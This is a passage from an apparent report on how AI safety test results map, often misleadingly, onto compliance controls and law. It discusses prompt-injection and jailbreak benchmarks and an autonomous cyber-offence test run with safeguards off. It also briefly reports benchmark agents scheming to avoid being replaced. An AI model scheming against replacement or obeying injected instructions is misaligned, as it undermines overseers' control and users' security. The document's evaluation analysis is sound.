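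Tests of AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks, fill some of the gaps that knowledge tests leave. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 benchmarks and finds that most of its risk categories are now the main focus of at least one. Nine deal mainly with safety among several agents. *Bench-2-CoP* found no questions in this area on collusion or poor coordination, but the two taxonomies differ, so the nine don't necessarily test either of those. All nine run in isolated environments and give agents only limited tools. Six measure only safety, so an agent that did nothing might score well.

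The same comparison also identifies a failure that none of the benchmarks tests for. When an agent works for a long time, software may summarise its earlier instructions to save space, and the summary could leave out a safety rule. A crosswalk with a row for agent safety would still show that row as covered. The Code's list has no entry for this failure either, so an audit that started from the Code's categories wouldn't have found it.

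### Starting with the rule instead of the test

Sorting old questions into new categories takes little work, but each category contains only questions that earlier researchers happened to write. The alternative is to start with the rules and write tests for them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe AIR 2024, an early attempt to prepare for this, as a taxonomy of 314 types of risk extracted from regulations and company policies. Other researchers used it to build AIR-Bench, a benchmark that tests models against risks that matter in different jurisdictions.

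This approach makes an empty category obvious before anyone runs a test. But if the designers write a few prompts for every category, coverage is 100% whatever the quality of the prompts, so someone still has to judge whether they test what the rule requires. Such a benchmark also needs updating when the rules change. For example, one built on the second draft of the Code would have a section on illegal discrimination that no longer corresponds to any of the four named risks.

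The Eticas taxonomy, which linked the leakage test in the first section to seven documents, starts with risks that auditors have seen in practice and then links them to rules. It lists the ways each risk can occur, and auditors attach tests to those. The entry on personal data leaks includes leaks between customers of the same system, but Eticas hasn't yet built a test for these, so their slot in the record is empty.

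Most of the taxonomy does not yet meet this standard. It has 70 active risks in ten categories, but Galdon Clavell and colleagues report running the full process only on selected risks in two categories, privacy and bias. The links to rules also need checking. The entry on unequal outcomes for protected groups has a "close" match to the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring, although the paper says elsewhere that the ban is separate from the Act's general duty to address bias. A test that finds unequal outcomes in a hiring system doesn't show whether anyone is using the system for social scoring.

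The paper also explains that this entry has no "exact" matches because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing. Yet it links the leakage risk to AIUC-1's "Prevent PII leakage" as an exact match, even though preventing a leak is an activity. By that reasoning, the link should have a weaker label.

Before choosing tests, a company also has to decide which risks apply to its product. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system for this step. The system combines a product description and a risk from MIT's taxonomy into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's voice-command system". It then breaks the claim into smaller ones, searches the web for evidence, and accepts the risk as relevant if the evidence supports more than half of the smaller claims. It doesn't write tests or interpret laws.

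Tirupathi and colleagues tested it on 200 cases based on real incidents, in which the risk had occurred, and on 120 cases that ChatGPT had written so that the risk would not apply. They worded the claims in two ways.

| Wording of the claim | Real risks missed (of 200) | Irrelevant risks flagged (of 120) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk applies | 4 | 33 | 0.91 |
| The risk does not apply | 23 | 11 | 0.91 |

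The second wording missed nearly six times as many real risks as the first, although both have the same F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that the wording makes little difference. But for a company deciding what to test, missing a risk is worse than a false alarm, because a missed risk will probably never be tested.

One of LITMUS's misses involved the property company Zillow, which had closed its home-buying business after a model predicted prices badly. When the researchers gave LITMUS an anonymous description of such a model, it found articles about accurate price prediction and rejected the risk of poor performance. The system also rejects a risk when it finds too little evidence either way. A new kind of product whose failures nobody has written about yet could therefore start with a short list of risks and soon have a test for each one.

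## What a control entry leaves out of a test result

An entry that links a test to a control can mislead even when the test addresses exactly the risk that the control covers, because most entries record little more than the test's name. They omit the score and its uncertainty, the conditions of the test, the model's version and safeguards, and any reasoning that connects the test to the product that people will use.

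### Controls that a failed test can satisfy

Under NIST's Measure 2.7, an AI system's security and resilience "are evaluated and documented", as quoted in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*. Suppose a company hires a red team, which gets confidential data out of the company's chatbot on every attempt. If the company writes this up, it meets the control, because it has evaluated the chatbot's security and documented the result. It would also meet the control if every attempt had failed. The test does have to address the security risks that the company identified earlier, under NIST's map function.

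Not every control works like this. NIST's Measure 2.6, on safety, requires a demonstration that the system is safe to deploy. AIUC-1's "Prevent PII leakage" requires an outcome, so a failed test is evidence that the control has not been met. Some controls are in between. One NIST requirement, which Secure Controls Framework quotes in its mapping, is that legal obligations are "understood, managed, and documented", and "managed" at least requires some action.

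It makes sense to word a control the way NIST words Measure 2.7, because if a bad result put a company out of compliance, the company would have an incentive to pick easy tests or to stop testing once it had a good score. NIST leaves the response to a bad result to its manage function. But a customer who reads "Measure 2.7: met" as "the system is secure" has misunderstood the control.

A crosswalk can spread this misunderstanding to other controls. If someone links Measure 2.7 to a control that requires a system to resist attacks, the company with the leaking chatbot can use its "met" on Measure 2.7 to claim that it meets the second control too. The evidence shows that the company fails the second control, but the link looks right because both entries concern security.

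Under OpenAI's safety policy, the outcome depends on the test result. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Running a test isn't enough to determine whether a model is Critical, because someone still has to read the score and decide whether the target was hardened.

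### The Zero Energy test and its control entry

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated company network for measuring how well a model can carry out an attack. Earlier ranges had a weak path for models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. Both OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run, without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

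Measure 2.7 is not the right place for this result, since it concerns attacks on an AI system and Zero Energy measures attacks by one. A better match is the duty in the EU's Code of Practice to assess the risk of cyber offence. A company might write the following entry:

> Cyber offence risk: evaluated and documented. Evidence: UK AI Security Institute, Zero Energy cyber range, GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026.

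The entry is true and its category is right, but a reader could easily take it as reassurance because a government institute has examined the model. The table lists what the entry leaves out, based on AISI's post and two news reports on its technical paper: *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

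| Missing from the entry | What AISI found or did |
|---|---|
| Score | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs |
| Effort | The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 |
| Defenders | Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack |
| Security settings | Some Windows protections were off, and the software updates dated from before September 2026 |
| Network | It was small, had no real users and didn't rely on cloud services, as most companies now do |
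| Goal | The models had to gain administrative control of one part of the network |
| Starting access | A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended |
| Model version | AISI tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November |
| Safeguards | The model's cyber safeguards were off |
| Use by people | AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker |

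These omissions bias the reader in different directions. With defenders, safeguards and the intended starting access, the models would probably have done worse. But Zorz reports that, according to AISI, better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results. The range also had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that often make real networks easier to attack. A reader who knows only that the test had limitations can't tell whether to adjust the result up or down.

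### How certain a perfect score is

If a model succeeds in twelve out of twelve runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 74% to 100%. A model with a true rate of 74% would still succeed in all twelve about one time in forty. For most purposes this hardly matters, because a model that takes over a network three times in four is nearly as worrying as one that always does. It would matter more for a control that sets a limit, such as a maximum failure rate of 1%.

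The interval also reflects only random variation between runs. All twelve runs used the same network with the same setup error, so they are weak evidence about how many other networks the model could take over. A hundred more runs on that network would narrow the interval, but the evidence about other networks would still be weak.

How testers count unfinished runs can also change a score. GPT-6 Astra's record is 11 out of 11 completed runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Leaving that run out is reasonable, but counting it as a failure would lower the score from 100% to 92%. In a test with more interruptions, how testers count them could decide whether a model passes.

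A headline figure may also describe an unusual run. The "five hours" in the title of Constantin's article refers to a single run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, both about a third of the median. That run is useful for judging how fast an attack could be, but the median is better for estimating what an attacker would typically spend.

Most safety benchmarks give readers little help in judging how uncertain the results are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 of them and finds that 94% acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. When researchers try to reduce it, they mostly check whether the human or automated graders agree. Fewer run the test several times or vary the wording of the prompts.

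### How much the choice of test matters

Two tests with the same label can produce different results because they put the model in different situations. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes a comparison of twelve models on four benchmarks:

- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks at a user's request.
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent obeys an attacker's instructions hidden in the data it reads.
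- ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules when it is under pressure to reach a target.

The table has the published results for five of the models, as the percentage of cases scored as unsafe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
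| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92 | 42 | 16 |

On these figures, Grok 4.20 is the least safe of the twelve on two benchmarks and the safest on AgentDojo. The researchers compared the overall rankings using Kendall's W, which is 0 if the rankings don't agree at all and 1 if they are identical. They got 0.10, which is no more agreement than expected by chance.

This result depends on what AgentDojo's "security" score measures. The researchers subtracted it from 1 to get the attack success rate. If the score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction would have made the safest models look the least safe. Recalculating W from the published scores gives about 0.19 with the AgentDojo column as printed, but 0.56 with the column reversed. The higher value would indicate moderate agreement and would be unlikely to arise by chance.

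The scores alone don't show whether a high AgentDojo number is good or bad. As printed, they have GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeying hidden instructions in every AgentDojo case but in none of the 50 InjecAgent cases, which is odd for two tests of the same weakness. The paper's explanation is that capable agents follow all instructions, including an attacker's, but then they should have followed some in InjecAgent too. Llama 4 Maverick's scores support the printed direction, because reversing the column would make it fairly safe on AgentDojo even though it is by far the worst on InjecAgent. The finding that the rankings are unrelated is uncertain until someone checks the direction of the scores. A control entry that gave the AgentDojo score as "1.00", with no indication of whether high is good, would be ambiguous in the same way.

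The InjecAgent results also give little basis for ranking the models. Ten of the twelve scored 0%, and each was tested on 50 cases, so their true rates could be as high as 7%.

The paper attributes the disagreement to six design choices:

- where the pressure on the agent comes from
- how realistic the environment is
- what tools the agent has
- who or what does the scoring
- whether the test judges single actions, final outcomes or patterns of behaviour
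- whether the test also measures how useful the agent is

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. The four benchmarks differ in several of these ways at once, so their scores can't show which difference matters. AgentDojo and InjecAgent are the most alike, with four of the six choices in common, yet some of the largest gaps in the table are between their scores. If the printed scores are right, either one of the two choices where they differ or something outside the six must have a large effect.

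Changing one condition within a single test gives clearer evidence. One benchmark in the same paper measures how often agents scheme, for example by trying to avoid being replaced. Removing one tool from the agent cut the rate from 59% to 3%. A control entry that said "tested for scheming" would be accurate for both versions of the test.

### Which model, with which safeguards

A safety result can go out of date with a single model release. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. If a company tested a product built on the older model and then switched to the newer one, its control entry could still read "cyber offence risk: evaluated". The entry would refer to a real test with a reassuring result, but that result would no longer apply to the product.

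Even a correct model name may not identify the version that was tested. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and the version on sale may differ from the one tested. Their safeguards certainly differ. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

AISI switches off a model's safeguards to find the most the model can do, and describes this as common practice in its account of an incident during its cyber testing. The result is useful to a government that wants to know what would happen if an attacker stole the model or got around its safeguards, but a company that wants to know what customers could do with its product needs a different test.

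The one relevant figure OpenAI has published comes from its tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even combined with the Zero Energy result, this doesn't mean that an attack would succeed 8.5% of the time. A 15-hour attack involves many steps, and a refusal at any of them might stop it, but an attacker can also rephrase a request and try again. The only way to find out is to run the range with the safeguards on, and the result may depend on the account used, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

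Short entries can make compatible results from different evaluators appear to conflict. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. AISI reports that the same model took over a hardened network in all eleven completed runs. Both could be correct, since Irregular may define "hardened" more strictly, and AISI's network had a setup error and some protections switched off. But in a compliance file with one line for each test, the two results would appear to contradict each other about hardened targets, and OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on the word "hardened". OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model, and Constantin reports that AISI considers its results consistent with that rating.

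### From a failure rate to harm in use

Test writers choose the prompts, so estimating how often failures will happen in use also requires knowing how often people make such requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* illustrates this with four categories from AIR 2024. For each category, it multiplies the share of prompts that Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

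| Category | Refusal rate in the test | Requests per 100,000 real queries | Requests not refused per 100,000 real queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |

The last column uses the paper's formula. The paper prints about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content, but the formula doesn't produce those figures, so they are probably mistakes. The correction doesn't change the main point. The model refuses a larger share of requests for sexual content than for violent content, but it would still answer about six times as many requests for sexual content because people ask for it much more often.

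These estimates are rough because they ignore severity and assume that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts in the same category, although test prompts may be more blatant. The method would work poorly for cyberattacks, because a single determined attacker could do great damage and would keep trying until the model complied.

The paper then goes a step further and estimates the money a company might lose in a year. It starts from HarmBench, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the tests involving copyright. It multiplies this rate by four other numbers:

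- the share of queries that try to get around the model's safeguards, about 1%
- the share of infringements that lead to legal action, about 0.2%
- the number of queries a medium-sized service receives in a year, about 3.6 million
- the average damages, about $31,600

Multiplying the five numbers gives a loss of roughly $14,000 a year. The estimate is deliberately crude, since the 1%, for example, includes attempts that have nothing to do with copyright. But only one of the five numbers comes from the safety test, and a service with a million users a day could lose a hundred times as much, or more, with the same test score.

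Two models with the same failure rate can also differ greatly in the harm they might do. The same researchers built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to US teenagers who describe mental health problems. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave responses below the "good" standard 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because the researchers assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These harms are estimated, not observed, and the estimate depends on guesses about how often teenagers ask for such advice. But a control entry that recorded only the 12.5% failure rate would make the two products look equally risky.

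### What better reporting would restore

Both papers propose ways for researchers to report tests more fully. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* has a minimum list of eight items. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* makes ten recommendations, which fall into three groups:

- To cover more risks, benchmark designers should state which risks they leave out, use more open-ended tests, and include known weaknesses of machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data.
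- To measure risk better, they should take account of how common harmful requests are, justify their severity scales and quantify uncertainty.
- To connect scores with real harm, they should define what they measure, record exact versions, base tests on real use, and revise them with the people affected.

These are researchers' proposals, and no company has to follow them. The next table matches them with what the control entry loses.

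| Lost information | *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* | *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* |
|---|---|---|
| Score and uncertainty | Variation between runs, with 95% confidence intervals | "Observed frequency" instead of "probability" |
| Test conditions | The assumed attacker, the agent's level of authority and the realism of the environment | Exact system prompts, scoring rules and random seeds |
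| Model version | No item | Access date, settings and a digital fingerprint of the model |
| Safeguards | No item | No item |
| Step to deployment | Scores weighted by severity, and how often the agent refuses harmless tasks | Omitted risks, frequency of requests in real use and severity |

Neither list requires testers to state whether the safeguards were on, which is surprising given how much safeguards affect the meaning of the Zero Energy result. The item on harmless refusals would identify agents that score well by doing nothing. Of the 40 agent benchmarks in the first paper, 24 can't identify such agents because they measure only safety.

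Most benchmark designers don't follow even the simplest of these recommendations. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) state which risks they don't cover. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

For Zero Energy, better reporting by the tester would change little, because AISI has already published the main limitations. The person who writes the control entry only has to copy them:

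> The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra for cyber offence risk on 10–13 November 2026, with a high-risk result. The model took over a simulated company network in 12 of 12 runs (95% interval 74–100%), at a median cost of $168. Safeguards were off, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra starting access. The test did not cover the released version with safeguards on. We have not yet assessed the result's relevance to our product.

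The company has to fill in the last line itself, because AISI doesn't know what tools the product gives the model, who can use it or which networks it can reach.

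## What crosswalk errors do to compliance claims

A company can use the same test to support four different claims: "we ran a relevant test", "this control is supported", "we conform to the standard" and "we comply with the law". Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it, so an error in mapping the test to a control can make the last three false even when the first is true.

### Four claims about one test

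Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It tests the software on pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, and finds almost no difference in the rankings. Its crosswalk links this test to a control that requires fair treatment regardless of sex, ethnicity, age or disability.

The claim "We ran a relevant test" is true, and would still be true if the software had ranked women far lower. It would be false only if the test were linked to the wrong subject. *Bench-2-CoP* reports 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, but nearly all the labels behind that figure concern hallucination or bias, so a company that relied on it would make this mistake.

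The claim "This control is supported" is only partly true, because the test covers one of the control's four characteristics. A plain link between the test and the control doesn't show that the coverage is partial. The claim would be false if the software had failed the test, because this control requires an outcome. It could also become false if the company replaced the underlying model and kept the old crosswalk entry.

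A company that says "We conform to the standard" is claiming to meet every requirement that applies to it. That claim can be untrue if the crosswalk wrongly marks even one control as covered, omits a requirement, or relies on a draft that changed before the standard was published.

"We comply with the law" can be false even if every link is correct, because the law may contain duties that the standard doesn't cover. The statement can also be true when the third claim is false, because standards are usually voluntary and a company may meet its legal duties another way.

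| Claim | What has to be true | Mapping errors that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| We ran a relevant test | The test took place and concerns the control's subject | A link to a control on a different subject |
| This control is supported | The result is good enough, applies to the current product and covers what the control requires | A link that omits the result or the version, or presents part of a control as the whole |
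| We conform to the standard | The company meets every requirement that applies to it | One control with false coverage, a missing requirement, or a table based on an old edition |
| We comply with the law | The company meets every legal duty that applies to its role and its system | Using an organisation-wide control as proof about one system, or a standard as proof of duties outside its scope |

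A false gap doesn't make any of these claims untrue, but it may stop a company from making a claim that it could justify.

### What the two kinds of error cost

When a crosswalk shows a false gap, the company may pay to repeat a test it has already run, or delay a sale while it looks for evidence. The search will often reveal the mistake. False coverage is harder to discover because people have no reason to check a requirement that the table marks as covered. In the hiring example, the first people harmed would be applicants whom the software ranks unfairly because of their age.

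The company therefore has an incentive to link tests to controls generously. It faces the consequences of a false gap immediately, but may never face any for false coverage. False gaps can still make a product less safe if a team spends its time on thirty of them and never reaches the one real gap on the list.

A company could decide which links to check by comparing the cost of a check with the expected cost of trusting the link. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of its links are wrong, and 30% of the controls behind wrong links have really failed. If an undetected failure costs $1 million, trusting a link has an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.30 × $1,000,000, or $15,000. A new $20,000 test would cost more than that. Spending $500 of someone's time on reading the test report and the control would be a good investment, even if the reader caught only one wrong link in ten.

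If an undetected failure cost only $30,000, the expected cost of trusting the link would be $450, and the reading wouldn't be worthwhile. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failure could do, which most crosswalks don't record.

### Thirty-eight links at 95%

Suppose a company supports each of ISO/IEC 42001's 38 controls with one link, each link has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 38 are right is 0.95³⁸, or about 14%. On average about two links are wrong (38 × 0.05 = 1.9), and there is a 30% chance that at least three are.

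To have a 95% chance that the whole table is right, the company would need an error rate of about one link in 740, far lower than any the medical mapping studies found. In the one ICD mapping article that reported precision, about a fifth of the suggested codes were wrong. At that rate, seven or eight of the 38 links would be wrong, and the chance of a perfect table would be about one in 4,400.

The chance of an error is higher when evidence passes through two tables. If each of the 38 controls depends on one link from a test to a risk category and another from that category to the control, the chance that all 76 links are right is 0.95⁷⁶, or 2%.

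These are probabilities that the links are right, not that the company conforms. A company may meet a control even if the evidence in its file is irrelevant. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation leave out controls if it can justify doing so, and a certification auditor may accept a plan to correct a minor problem. A company therefore won't necessarily lose its certificate because of an error in one link.

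Spot checks are a weak remedy. If two of the 38 links are wrong, an auditor who picks five at random has only a 25% chance of finding at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 30, so it makes more sense to check them all.

### When links share the same mistake

Errors in a real crosswalk are unlikely to be independent, because one person may have drawn all the links or misunderstood a term that appears in many of them. In the next table, each link still has a 95% chance of being right, but the way errors cluster varies by row. The middle row groups the links by the standard's nine objectives.

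| How errors cluster | Chance that all 38 links are right | Average number wrong | Average number wrong if any are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each link is wrong or right independently | 14% | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| All the links under an objective are wrong or right together | 63% | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| All 38 links are wrong or right together | 95% | 1.9 | 38 |

Shared errors make both a perfect table and a very bad one more likely. A customer who buys from one company might prefer the last row, since the table is probably fine. A regulator who oversees hundreds of companies that all use the same commercial crosswalk has more reason to worry, because one misreading could affect all of them at once.

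*EU AI Act* (Saxton, 2026), a crosswalk between the Act and Saxton's own AI Adoption Controls Framework, shows how such errors could arise. Of 31 items from the Act, Saxton counts 17 that a control meets directly, 13 that controls meet in part and one that is deliberately out of scope. Saxton drafted the table with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and reviewed it the next day, rating confidence as high for 26 items and medium for five.

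If the AI or Saxton interpreted "direct" too loosely, the mistake could affect many of the 17 direct matches. The confidence ratings might not reveal it, because they come from the same process. To Saxton's credit, the page states who made and reviewed the table, and when. Most of the published crosswalks discussed earlier give readers much less information.

A second review helps most when the reviewer starts from different material. Fabiano (2026), in *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, tested one way to do this on fourteen legal instruments connected with the AI Act. After recording a link from one law to another, Fabiano rebuilt the link starting from the second law and checked it against both texts. This exposed six wrong article references, three wrong descriptions of a link's legal character, and one case where two published descriptions of the same link differed.

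The three wrong legal descriptions are probably the most serious errors. A lawyer who follows a wrong article number will usually land on an irrelevant passage and notice. But a link can join the right two passages and still mislead the reader about the legal consequences of meeting one of them.

### A table with legal force

Most crosswalks have no legal effect, but European product law has an exception. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"), though authorities can still show that it doesn't.

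A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body adopts at the European Commission's request. It creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission confirms that it accurately reflects the law and submits a reference to it, which is then published in the EU's Official Journal.

EN 18286 is the first standard to complete this process for the AI Act. It covers quality management systems, the procedures a provider uses to make sure its AI systems comply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard supporting the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision.

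The limits of the presumption are in an annex that is itself a crosswalk. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for comment that October, contains a table linking parts of the Act to clauses of the standard. The rows below come from that draft, and a company would need to check them against the published standard.

| Part of the AI Act | Clause in the draft | Remark in the draft |
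|---|---|---|
| Article 17(1)(d), procedures for testing and validation | 8.4 | None |
| Article 17(1)(g), the risk management system | 8.1 | Applies only with a risk management system that complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(1)(i), procedures for reporting serious incidents | 9.5 | None |
| Article 17(2), adapting the system to the provider's size | None | Not covered |

Unlike ordinary AI crosswalks, this table has a condition in the second row, an explicit blank in the last, and a defined legal consequence for following the listed clauses. According to the annex, the presumption lasts only while the standard's reference remains in the Official Journal.

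The first row is the most relevant to safety tests. If the hiring company follows clause 8.4, authorities will presume that it has suitable procedures for testing its software. They won't presume that the software is accurate or secure, because those requirements are in Article 15. The draft assigns that article to two other standards, one on accuracy and robustness and one on cybersecurity. A company could have excellent testing procedures and learn from them that its software doesn't meet Article 15.

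Claims about the standard can easily go further than its annex supports. BSI, the British standards body, described the British edition as providing a "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". In the draft's annex, 15 of the 17 rows concern a single article, and one of those 15 is marked "Not covered". A buyer who took BSI's description literally could believe the presumption extended to human oversight, data quality and accuracy.

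The other standards will take longer. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality website, lists 18 published documents from the European committee on AI and 35 in development. The 18 include technical reports on subjects such as environmental sustainability, so they don't provide 18 presumptions of conformity. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity standard went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. The standard couldn't give a presumption of conformity until the Commission had then reviewed it.

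The Act also provides a limited presumption for cybersecurity certificates issued under a separate EU regulation. Fabiano uses this to show why a link needs a legal description, since other product laws use the same certification framework differently. Someone who copied the link from a crosswalk for another product law could misstate the certificate's legal effect, even if they identified the correct certificate.

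### Where ISO/IEC 42001 fits

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Dhiman explained in August 2026 that harmonised standards were meant to link voluntary standards to the law, but no standard had been harmonised yet. EN 18286 now provides that link for quality management, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't certify conformity with EN 18286.

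The draft of EN 18286 includes a table comparing its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001. The table shows no ISO counterpart for the regulatory compliance strategy or for the whole chapter on operation and control, which covers suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

Joining the draft's two tables shows what these blanks could mean for a certified company. Article 17(1) has thirteen lettered duties. For four of them, every clause that the draft lists falls under one of the two blank entries:

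- a strategy for regulatory compliance, including how the company manages changes to its systems
- the technical specifications and standards it will use
- monitoring the system after sale
- reporting serious incidents

Some of these gaps may be false. The comparison works mostly with whole chapters, and ISO/IEC 42001 does have a control on operating and monitoring AI systems. A certified company would probably have useful monitoring records, but it couldn't assume they met the European duty.

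Overlooking a single verb can make a crosswalk as misleading as omitting a row. The European draft has a passage, adapted from ISO/IEC 42001, on letting staff report concerns about an AI system. In the ISO standard, such a process is one of the 38 controls. Under the draft, a provider "can" set one up, and in standards "can" indicates a possibility, whereas "shall" indicates a requirement. A crosswalk would naturally match the two passages because they share a subject and much of their wording. But a company could conform to the draft without any such process, then wrongly use its conformity as evidence for the ISO control.

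### Which duties already apply

A compliance claim also depends on the date. Most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Dhiman explains that the EU did so partly because the supporting standards were late.

| Duties | Date they apply from |
|---|---|
| The Act's original bans | 2 February 2025 |
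| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| New bans on AI for making non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed fields such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The last two dates come from a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the others come from Dhiman. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, gives 27 July 2026 as the date the changes entered into force.

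The hiring company therefore has about a year before the high-risk duties apply to it. If it claims compliance today, it is claiming only that it is ready to comply. It can use that year to check the links in its crosswalk while mistakes are still fairly easy to fix.

A crosswalk from early 2026 would have the wrong date for the high-risk duties and no row for the new bans. The wrong date might make a company rush unnecessarily, and the missing row could make it overlook a ban already in force. A review that compared the crosswalk only with the 2024 version of the Act wouldn't reveal either error.

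### State laws that refer to frameworks

Some American states have given AI frameworks a role in their laws, though none of the three approaches below works like the European presumption.

Colorado's original AI Act, SB 24-205, allowed companies to use NIST's AI framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as part of an affirmative defence, which the accused company has to prove. The company had to follow the framework and also find and fix the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It could use a different recognised framework if its requirements were substantially equivalent to the Act's own, or stricter.

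Under that last option, a company using another framework would have had to argue in court that the framework's requirements matched the law's. A crosswalk that only listed related topics wouldn't have shown this. NIST offers no certificate for its AI framework, so a company relying on that framework would have had to use its own records as evidence. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026, so a company can no longer assume that records prepared for the old defence will help it.

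Texas gave frameworks a narrower role in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025. A company can defend itself if it discovered a violation through testing, including red-team testing, whether or not it follows a framework. It can also defend itself if it discovered the violation through an internal review, but only if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk.

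"Substantially" allows for some mapping errors. One wrong link among dozens might not matter, but a shared error that left a whole function of the framework without evidence probably would. A company that found its violation through a red-team test would have a defence that doesn't depend on its crosswalk.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, instead concerns what companies publish. It requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe how they incorporate national and international standards, and developers could include a crosswalk there. The law also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

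Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, but the developer's crosswalk links that promise to a test of general programming skill. If the developer then reports that it has kept the promise, the report is false. The exception might protect the developer if a competent reviewer had made the link and recorded a sensible reason. The exception would be much harder to rely on if an employee had already pointed out the mistake.

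### The MORSECORP settlement

A wrong assessment can become a legal problem, as it did in one cybersecurity case. In March 2025, the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had broken the False Claims Act, a US law against knowingly submitting false claims for government money. The case involved a wrong compliance score and an unproven claim of equivalence, though it had nothing to do with AI and a crosswalk was not the central issue.

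The company's contracts with the Army and Air Force required it to implement all the controls in NIST Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements for organisations that hold sensitive government information. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* lists facts that the company admitted:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | MORSECORP reported a score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110 |
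| July 2022 | An outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142 |
| March 2023 | The government served a subpoena about its cybersecurity practices |
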